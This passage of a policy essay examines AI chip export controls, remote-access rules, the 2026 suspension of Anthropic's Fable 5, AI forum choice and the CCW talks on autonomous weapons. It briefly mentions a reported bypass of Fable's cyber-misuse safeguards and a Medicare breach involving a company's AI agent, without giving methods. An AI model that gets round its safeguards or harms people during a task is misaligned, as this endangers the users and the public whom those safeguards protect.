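The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2026 it relaxed the rules for some of them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips, such as Nvidia's H200, that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets certain conditions. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. BIS still presumes it will refuse license applications for more powerful chips.

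To protect American buyers, the exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. For security, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The relaxation applies only to exports directly from the United States. Sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries still face a presumption of refusal. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that these sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is located, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

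Chips are much easier to divert than factory machines, because a buyer in a country without restrictions can resell them. BIS has tried to prevent this country by country. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but BIS had already approved its government and certain companies to receive such chips without one.

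The extent of the leak is disputed. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow exporters to sell these chips to China. The claim is based on DePue's own research and does not establish whether the companies used smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

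### Computing power over the internet

A company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time in someone else's data centre and working over the internet. BIS had long advised that providing computing power this way was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Since the restrictions began, data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented capacity to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh.

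The rule of November 2026 tries to stop companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo from using large amounts of computing power remotely. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP of remote computing. That is the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such companies on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

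Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Operators also cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among sites that function as a single system. But a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, or use a front company whose owners are hard to trace.

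The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It is too early to judge how much the rule will reduce Chinese access, because the 90-day period for data centres runs until mid-February 2027.

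### Model weights and access to models

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied only to models that were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations and whose weights the developer had kept closed (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*). The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, including the control on weights. The United States therefore has no standing export control designed for model weights. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, so the main barrier to theft is the developer's own computer security.

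Most people who use a closed model never obtain its weights; they send questions to the developer's servers, which return answers. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict this kind of access. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

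Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It objected that other public models could find the same software flaws, but complied.

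The order in effect shut down both models worldwide, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time and suspended them for everyone, Americans included. The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A government can shut off a closed model within hours, but a control based on nationality is hard to apply to a service that identifies its users by little more than an account. The order also did not cover models from other companies.

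### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for export controls. Once a developer has published the weights, people can copy them to computers in any country, and no government can recall them. Even the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict such models. The best of them now come from China, where Washington has no authority over what developers publish. When Anthropic tested other models on the software flaws that had prompted the June order, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same ones as Fable 5. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

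If that gap holds, denying foreigners access to a newly released American model would only delay them by about three months, until they could download something similar. That delay may still be worthwhile, for example because it would give software companies time to repair flaws that the new model can find. But it is too short to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation. The estimate is for general performance, so the delay could be longer or shorter for a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen.

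A short gap does not prove that chip controls have failed. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is one of the companies that DePue accused of using restricted chips. If the accusation is true, the gap partly reflects weak enforcement, and stricter enforcement might widen it. Chips also matter after a model's release, because running it for millions of users takes a lot of computing power. A single malicious user needs far less, so chip controls do much more to slow a rival state or company than to stop a criminal who downloads a finished model.

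Singh reports that American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, which worries developers in China. A ban could stop law-abiding American companies from using these models, but it would not remove the files from computers in other countries, and people planning a crime would have little reason to obey it.

### A substitute for arms control?

Supporters of using export controls in place of arms control argue that a treaty would be difficult to reach. The United States and China would have to agree on limits and then find a way to verify them, whereas a few supplier states can restrict chips without China's consent. Because chips are physical objects, officials can also count and inspect them more easily than software. Supporters add that slowing a rival's military AI reduces the danger even if the rival never agrees to any limits.

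*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare chips to plutonium and enriched uranium, the scarce materials that make it possible to control nuclear weapons at the source. One proposal, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), combines control of chips with obligations for the suppliers. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out. Unlike the present controls, this would give other countries something in return for accepting limits.

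The main objection is that export controls restrict only the other side. In an arms control treaty each party gives something up, but the January 2026 rule ties Chinese purchases of a chip to American purchases, which it does not cap. BIS states in the rule that its conditions should keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This policy aims to keep the United States ahead and does not limit what it may build. It also creates no lasting obligation. Washington decided on its own to open the Chinese market to the H200 in January, and again to tighten access through foreign data centres ten months later.

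One-sided limits can also make a later agreement harder to reach. Hatz recounts how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that a rival is unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

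The evidence that chip controls have already damaged cooperation on AI is weaker. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, weeks after Washington tightened its chip rules. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the restrictions on foreign data centres came out on the day President Trump left for China to meet President Xi. The two governments can therefore pursue controls and direct talks at the same time. The controls may still reduce what each side is willing to disclose about its most advanced systems.

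A more basic limit is that export controls govern who receives a technology, while many of the risks come from those who already have it. They would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where American forces were using an American system, or the Medicare breach, where an American company ran its own agent. In the pathogen case, they could keep a closed American model from a foreign user, but not from an American one.

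None of the new summits or UN bodies coordinates export controls, and they are unlikely to start, because China takes part in many of them and would hardly help draft restrictions aimed at itself. Supplier states instead add the entries that Russia has blocked to their own control lists, match their allies' rules, or make separate deals such as the one between the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Informal supplier groups can have lasting effects, as the older regimes have had, but no comparable group has agreed on a common list for cloud computing, model weights or access to models.

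## Why a state would choose a new forum

Gaps in treaties and export controls only partly explain why governments created new forums. In 2023, a government that found the rules on AI inadequate could have asked the CCW for a wider mandate, gone to the UN General Assembly or proposed new entries for the Wassenaar list. Some went to the Assembly, but others started new summits, which take money, staff and political attention. Political scientists have studied similar choices in trade, health and arms control, and their work suggests several possible reasons.

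### How states choose among institutions

*Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, by Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, describes four options for a government facing a new problem. It can use the institution that normally handles such problems, select another existing one, change an institution's basic rules, or create a new institution. States would take an unknown virus to the World Health Organization without much debate. They have more choice in a trade dispute within North America, because both the regional trade agreement and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have procedures for it.

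Jupille and colleagues assume that governments have limited time and foresight, so officials start with the existing institution rather than compare every possible arrangement. They consider the next option only if the results are clearly inadequate, and they settle for the first arrangement that is good enough. If this is right, states should mostly keep using existing institutions and rarely create new ones, except after a breakdown or a major crisis such as the Second World War.

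Diplomacy on autonomous weapons followed this order. States began discussing them in the CCW in 2013, and Austria and its partners turned to the General Assembly only ten years later. The summits on military AI and frontier models fit the theory less well, because governments created them before any older institution had tried to address the subject and failed.

A state may choose a new forum partly because informal ones are easy to create. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, count 149 informal intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815. They define these as groups of three or more states whose senior representatives meet repeatedly and share stated expectations, but which have no founding treaty or secretariat. The Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group are examples. About 32 per cent of the informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared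 with 4 per cent of formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that governments want to keep their autonomy on security matters, talk in confidence and act quickly as threats and coalitions change. *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, by Manulak and Snidal, reports that the number of informal bodies has grown from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal organisations has risen only from 320 to 340.

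The AI summits resemble these informal bodies, but a wish for secrecy explains little about why states would choose them. *What does global military AI governance need?* (Javadi and Onderco, 2024) reports that the first REAIM summit drew 2,000 people, including many from companies and universities. Autonomy and speed are more plausible reasons.

*Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) explains that states can make collective decisions in informal groups without creating legal obligations or giving authority to an international organisation. Members of the export control regimes do this whenever they agree on a control list.

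### Moving an issue to get a different result

Sometimes a state moves an issue to another institution because it expects to lose in the one that already deals with it. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) describe how dissatisfied states use one international institution to challenge another. They call this regime shifting when the states turn to an existing institution, and competitive regime creation when they set up a new one. Helfer's *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (2009) applies the first concept to patents and copyright.

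Both strong and weak states move issues from one forum to another, as they have done with intellectual property. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stricter patent rules, but developing countries resisted them in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote. Rich countries then moved the subject to trade negotiations and in 1994 obtained an agreement that members can enforce through the World Trade Organization. Developing countries later challenged that agreement in bodies that deal with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights.

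The CCW has lost subjects to other forums in a similar way. Its rules on landmines were weak, and its members could not agree on much stricter ones. In the mid-1990s, states that wanted a ban began separate negotiations with campaigners, and they signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia opposed both treaties.

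The United States has also gone around an existing institution. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, but had to let it go because there was no legal basis for seizing the cargo. The following year the United States and ten partners launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal group whose members promise to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Members also seek agreements to board ships registered in other countries. By 2012 the group had more than 100 participants, though not China, India or Brazil. The United States also sought support from the Security Council, which passed Resolution 1540 within a year of the launch. At China's insistence, the resolution does not mention interdiction.

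Morse and Keohane argue that a challenge of this kind requires a credible alternative. Members of the old institution have a reason to adapt if they believe that the dissatisfied states can and will leave, but a member with a veto may block the change. Morse and Keohane therefore expect more challenges where change requires unanimity, although they do not test this systematically.

A related strategy is forum shopping, in which a state chooses among several institutions that could all take its case. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch 2007) examines how governments choose whether to file a trade complaint under a regional agreement, at the WTO, or not at all. The choice depends partly on whether a government wants a precedent that applies to all its trading partners, only a few, or none. For similar reasons, a state that wants a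 norm on military AI only among its allies might avoid the UN.

Older institutions often survive such challenges, so several institutions end up covering the same subject. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for this in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources. A regime complex can also form without a challenge, whereas Morse and Keohane apply their concept only where a new institution contradicts or significantly changes the rules or practices of an older one. Austria's move to the General Assembly comes close to meeting that condition, but the frontier AI summits had no older institution to challenge.

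### Rival explanations for the AI forums

The table lists seven explanations for the new forums and the evidence that would help to test each one.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The old forum's mandate is too narrow | The new forum takes up subjects outside that mandate | Both forums cover the same subjects |
| One state can block the old forum | Founders tried it, met a veto and can now go ahead | Founders never tried it, or the new forum also needs consensus |
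| The old forum is too slow | The new one reaches comparable commitments sooner | The new one is faster only because it asks for less |
| The old forum lacks companies and experts | They help to shape the new forum's results | They merely attend, or states leave them out |
| Founders want to choose the members | Invitations or terms keep out capable rivals | Founders work to bring rivals in |
| Hosts want influence and prestige | Governments launch competing events and lose interest after their turn | Hosts pay for follow-up work and let others lead |
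| States want to look active without binding rules | Founders promote voluntary texts and oppose a treaty | Founders also work for a treaty |

The narrow mandates of older bodies best explain the forums on civilian AI, because none of those bodies had a continuing process on the security risks of frontier models. This explanation also fits REAIM, which covers military uses of AI well beyond weapons. It explains the General Assembly's talks on autonomous weapons less well, because the CCW was already discussing them. The CCW's parties could also have widened its mandate by consensus, so a mandate may stay narrow because a single state can block any change.

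Vetoes matter most for autonomous weapons. Harjani (2025) writes in *Military AI Governance in 2024* that countries frustrated with the slow CCW talks looked for new venues. Austria followed its General Assembly resolution with a conference in April 2024, and neither required consensus. Avoiding a veto does not explain the British summit on frontier AI, since there were no existing negotiations for an opponent to block.

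It can be hard to tell whether a body is slow and may eventually agree, or is deadlocked and may never do so. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses trade talks to show that larger negotiations take longer. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut. A summit can publish a declaration in days, but this is weak evidence that it is a faster forum, because governments have less to argue about when a text creates no obligations.

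The need to involve companies and experts helps to explain REAIM, whose programme included technical demonstrations and an academic forum. It does not explain the US Political Declaration on military AI, which Washington addressed only to states. Companies also choose which forums to attend. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI firms had joined an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

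The evidence that founders wanted to exclude rivals is mixed. Iran complained about its exclusion from the first REAIM summit. But that summit's final text did not mention the US declaration, apparently to keep the support of China and others, according to Javadi and Onderco. Britain also invited China to Bletchley Park. The US declaration was open to every state, yet Javadi and Onderco interpret it as an attempt to build a coalition around an American view of military AI, with China in mind.

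This interpretation fits a broader argument in Vabulas and Snidal's *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (2020) that established powers use informal bodies to preserve their privileges while adapting to a new balance of power. Hatz reports that critics of selective membership say a club of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, as they say the nuclear regime has done.

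Influence and prestige were clearly among the motives for the US declaration. The United States presented it on the last day of the Dutch summit, surprising the organisers. Javadi and Onderco interpret this as a message that progress on military AI required American leadership. The Netherlands, by contrast, worked with South Korea, which hosted the second summit, and the two countries led a resolution on military AI at the UN in 2024. They may have wanted prestige too, but they were also willing to have the subject discussed in a body that neither controlled.

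The least flattering explanation is that governments use voluntary forums to avoid binding rules. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, point out that some states may support an informal body to block a formal one. The United States has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons while promoting a voluntary declaration, which fits this explanation. But a government that sincerely considers existing law sufficient and wants help applying it could do the same. Austria's campaign is evidence against the explanation as a general rule, because Austria went to the General Assembly to make progress towards regulation.

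Members of a single forum may have different motives. Vabulas and Snidal cite the Basel Committee, where governments cooperate on banking supervision but bring different national interests. No single explanation fits every AI forum. The veto best explains the General Assembly's talks on autonomous weapons, and the lack of an existing forum best explains the frontier AI summits. REAIM had a wide subject and an open format that the CCW lacked, while the US declaration owed more to Washington's desire to lead.

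### How much consensus reduces the odds

A large body that needs consensus can be frustrating because a proposal can fail even when each member is unlikely to object. Suppose that each of the CCW's 128 parties independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent. If each party has a 5 per cent chance of objecting, the figure falls to 0.95^128, or about 0.1 per cent. For the proposal to have an even chance of passing, each party's chance of objecting would have to be only about 0.5 per cent.

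A proposal is more likely to pass by vote than by consensus. If all 128 parties vote and two-thirds must be in favour, a proposal fails only when at least 43 oppose it. If each party has a 5 per cent chance of opposing it, the average number of opponents would be between six and seven, so the proposal would almost certainly pass. Consensus is also easier to reach in a smaller group. If each of the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of agreement would be 66 per cent.

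Governments do not decide independently. Allies coordinate, and a state that dislikes a proposal can stay silent if it expects a major power to object. Consensus is therefore easier than the calculation implies. If the 128 parties acted as five blocs, each with a 5 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of agreement would be 77 per cent. But some parties are more likely to object than others. A single party with a 90 per cent chance of objecting reduces the chance of agreement to at most 10 per cent, whatever the others do. Russia's vetoes in the Wassenaar Arrangement show that a small membership does not solve this problem.

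The calculation is also based on a fixed proposal, whereas diplomats usually rewrite a text until nobody objects. A consensus body may therefore agree quite often, but on texts that commit states to less. The CCW's parties, for example, have agreed to work on an instrument without deciding whether it will be binding.

Voting prevents a single state from blocking a text, but it doesn't bind the states that lose or change their minds. A text adopted over the objections of the main military powers could therefore be strong but fail to cover most of the relevant weapons.

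Losing a vote may still affect how those powers behave. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that starting or moving to a rival forum leaves dissatisfied states worse off in the short run, and that accepting this loss shows how serious they are. Members of the old institution may then offer concessions they had refused before. If this argument applies to AI, the General Assembly's talks could make the CCW's members more willing to compromise, even if the talks never produce a treaty.

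### One central body or several

Together, the new forums may work less well than a single institution would, even if each has a good reason to exist. Cihon and colleagues examined this question in 2020, before the present summits existed, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

A central body could have more authority. States and other organisations take the WTO's rules so seriously that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Central authority could also prevent contradictory rules. For years, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace the chemicals it restricted with hydrofluorocarbons, which contribute strongly to global warming. No institution had the authority to settle this conflict between ozone and climate policy, and it took decades to resolve.

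Overlapping forums take up diplomats' time. Each has its own meetings, drafts and requests for information, and a small foreign ministry may have only a few people to follow all of them. Campaign groups and universities have the same difficulty. Large states can send experts to every forum, so having many forums may give them more influence, even if each one is open to all.

Several forums may also produce inconsistent texts. If one declaration calls for human control over every strike and another for only an appropriate degree of human judgment, a government can cite the less demanding one and say it follows international norms. States can also choose the weakest venue from the start. Cihon and colleagues note that governments sometimes try to satisfy critics at home by moving a subject to a forum without real powers.

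One disadvantage of a central institution is the time it takes to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. AI would change greatly in that time. An established organisation may also adapt badly to new problems, and a company or state that wants to influence it needs to lobby only one body. If it performs poorly but survives, it can discourage governments from starting something better.

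A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A central AI institution would need the same reluctant powers to join and might have to weaken its rules to include them. With separate agreements on testing, liability and limits on use, a major power could accept one even if it refused the rest.

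Having several forums also allows the overall effort to survive if one fails, whereas an effort that relies on a single organisation can collapse with it. This argument is sound for failures that affect only one forum, such as a veto in the CCW or a host government losing interest. It is weaker when a major power opposes limits on AI everywhere, because that power can refuse its consent in every forum, and extra forums cannot make up for its absence.

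Some scholars expect separate institutions to coordinate on their own and learn from one another's experiments. Trade offers some support for this, since many separate agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body might be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse. They recommended monitoring whether the separate institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and take up neglected problems.

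Whether several forums are better than one may also depend on the task. States that disagree about how much human control a weapon needs may benefit from several places to test ideas. For reporting accidents, however, speed matters and a common procedure would help. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach through a public mailbox, and several competing warning systems could leave the next company just as unsure whom to contact.

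## Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

If governments start new forums to escape a veto, the talks on autonomous weapons should provide the clearest evidence of it. The veto can explain the new forums only if it changed what states could agree on in the CCW, and if voting in the UN General Assembly then let the majority do more.

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. At the sixth, in December 2021, most of them wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were primarily responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States had suggested two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but few states supported that either. The parties settled for ten days of talks in 2022, which produced a report that Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022) calls hollowed out.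 The report's first draft had contained many elements of a legal response that most delegations supported.

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier approach, in which states would ban certain autonomous weapons and limit how armed forces develop and use the others. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision about a very mixed category. For decades, warships have carried defences that shoot down missiles automatically. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* reports that, according to a lawyer for the ICRC, these systems operate far from civilians and comply with the law of war. The ICRC's proposal would have states regulate such systems but ban those that target people.

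Governments that accept the two tiers may still disagree about what to prohibit. A ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully only restates existing law, but a ban on every autonomous weapon that targets people would change it, since a soldier is normally a legitimate target. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complains in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the CCW's experts have never addressed autonomous weapons that target people.

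### How the 2023 draft shrank

The 2023 talks show how a detailed proposal can change when every state has a veto. Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the GGE that year. Most states supported the two-tier approach at the first session in March, so Damico prepared an ambitious draft report for the second session in May. Boulanin followed the debate clause by clause, and the table lists the main changes.

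| Subject | The chair's draft | Main objections | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further intervention | China found the wording unclear; Russia said the group had not discussed it enough | Nothing |
| Prohibition | No use if users cannot anticipate and control the effects of an attack as humanitarian law requires | Russia wanted to delete the sentence; the United States opposed a stricter version | No use of weapons that are incapable of lawful use |
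| Human control | Those responsible must be able, where feasible, to interrupt, disable or otherwise control the weapon | The United States and Britain said humanitarian law does not require an ability to interrupt | A statement that "control" is needed to comply with the law, without the word "human" |
| Accountability | A responsible chain of command, a design that makes it possible to attribute responsibility, and training for users | Russia said these were matters for each state; India criticised the wording on responsibility | Training |
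| Incidents | Mechanisms to report and investigate incidents | India opposed the mechanism for investigations; Russia opposed common standards | Nothing |
| Unintended attacks | Systems predictable and reliable enough for people to understand the likely consequences | Russia again said that states should decide for themselves | Nothing |

Boulanin calls the surviving prohibition rather tautological, because it bans the use of weapons that are already unlawful. The original clause on control would have let an officer test a weapon by asking whether anyone could switch it off, but the final wording offers no such test.

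Opponents of the stricter clauses often argued that existing humanitarian law did not contain them. The United States, Britain, Russia and Israel made this objection to a requirement that weapons be predictable, explainable and traceable. The American and British armed forces had adopted similar principles for their own use of AI, so their governments were resisting an international obligation more than the principles. Austria and Mexico replied that the CCW exists to develop humanitarian law further. Their argument about the purpose of the talks is better, because the group cannot develop the law if it may only restate existing rules.

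The threat of a veto also affected the text before anyone objected to it. Damico left ethics and human control out of the prohibition because they had too little support, and at least 13 states, including Austria, Germany and Pakistan, criticised the omission. The effect of consensus is therefore hard to measure from the recorded objections alone. A vote might not have saved every clause, but broad support for the two-tier approach suggests that a majority would have kept more of them.

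The group then failed to agree on its next mandate. The United States thought the existing one was still broad enough, while Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument. In November 2023, the CCW's parties compromised by telling the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). Treaty supporters could regard the elements as a first draft, and opponents could regard them as material for a voluntary code.

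### Taking the subject to the General Assembly

Several states had warned for years that they would take the issue to another forum if the GGE kept disappointing them. In October 2023 a group led by Austria submitted a resolution to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolution raised wider security concerns, such as the risk of an arms race, and asked the UN Secretary-General to report on states' views. The committee approved it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against.

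Russia called the GGE the only ideal forum and said the resolution would fragment the discussion, according to the UN's summary of the meeting, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour but said it did not support a parallel process that might undermine the GGE. Boulanin writes that American, British and French support depended on the resolution naming the GGE as the main forum. The large majority that voted for the resolution in 2023 was therefore not voting to leave the CCW.

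The committee has passed a resolution on the subject every year since, and the requests have become more demanding.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the CCW's elements, with a view to future negotiations |
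| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules on autonomous weapons |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports the 2026 vote.

Small changes in these totals mean little, because the full Assembly votes again on each resolution the committee approves, and some delegations take part in only one of the votes. In 2024 support rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the Assembly because Botswana, Grenada and three other states added their votes, according to a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The Assembly adopted the next resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the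 UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

Support held steady even though the request grew from a report to negotiations, but the opposition changed. In October 2026 the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. The United States had voted in favour three years earlier, and India, which had previously voted against, no longer did. China abstained in both years. A French researcher quoted by Excélsior describes China's position as calculated ambiguity, because it says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

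These votes only partly support the deadlock explanation. Austria and its partners could now pass texts over Russia's objection, but they used the Assembly mainly to put pressure on the CCW. The Assembly has not opened treaty negotiations of its own, although no rule prevents it from doing so. Many of the states that voted in favour want a treaty that the major powers will accept, and they kept returning to Geneva to seek one.

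### The elements of September 2026

Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026. Over three years, delegations spent 30 days of formal meetings on his "rolling text", a single draft that he revised after each round of comments. The last session was due to end on 4 September 2026. The report was still unfinished that evening, so In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September.

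The states agreed on a definition, which had been impossible in 2023. The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems) defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In den Bosch put the group's understanding of the definition on record before the final session ended, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had rejected proposals to go by its purpose or primary function. A drone sold as remotely piloted would therefore fall within the definition if it could also find and attack targets by itself. In den Bosch also distinguished between a general class of targets and a particular formation that soldiers have picked out. A weapon that makes its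 own choice within a general class counts as autonomous.

In den Bosch later listed the text's other main elements for the CCW's parties, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. They include control and human judgment in the use of these weapons, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability. The text thus referred again to humans and to accountability, after the group had cut most of the language on accountability in 2023.

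But a few states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on large cuts in the last week and obtained them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. It also removed the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Similar wording had disappeared three years earlier. Some of the idea remained, because In den Bosch said that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

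The states that agreed on the text did not all agree on its legal force. Just before the group finished, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations. Turkey would read "must" in the text as referring to duties that each state already has. For example, Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it did not accept that the passage on reviewing new weapons obliged it to conduct such reviews under that treaty. It added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey could accept fairly strong wording because it interpreted the wording as having so little effect, and other reluctant states may have done the same.

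The experts recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. By then 76 states had expressed support for negotiations, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that the elements should become the basis for a treaty. Russia praised the report and called the CCW the best possible platform, but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It also wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

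### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The ICRC and campaigners wanted the negotiations to last only a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, urged delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument.

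On the first day Russia refused to approve the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but the meeting could not proceed without Russia, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The dispute was partly about Ukraine. Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to stop the European Union, which attends as an observer, from denouncing the war at the conference. Russia kept observers out, and delegates got around the veto by continuing informally, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The consensus rule thus let a dispute over another subject hold up the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disputes had also kept the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

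The United States opposed binding rules and proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian, and relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, said that Russia deliberately held up the talks, while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. Even without Russia, the conference would not have agreed to negotiate a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, Stanciuc reports.

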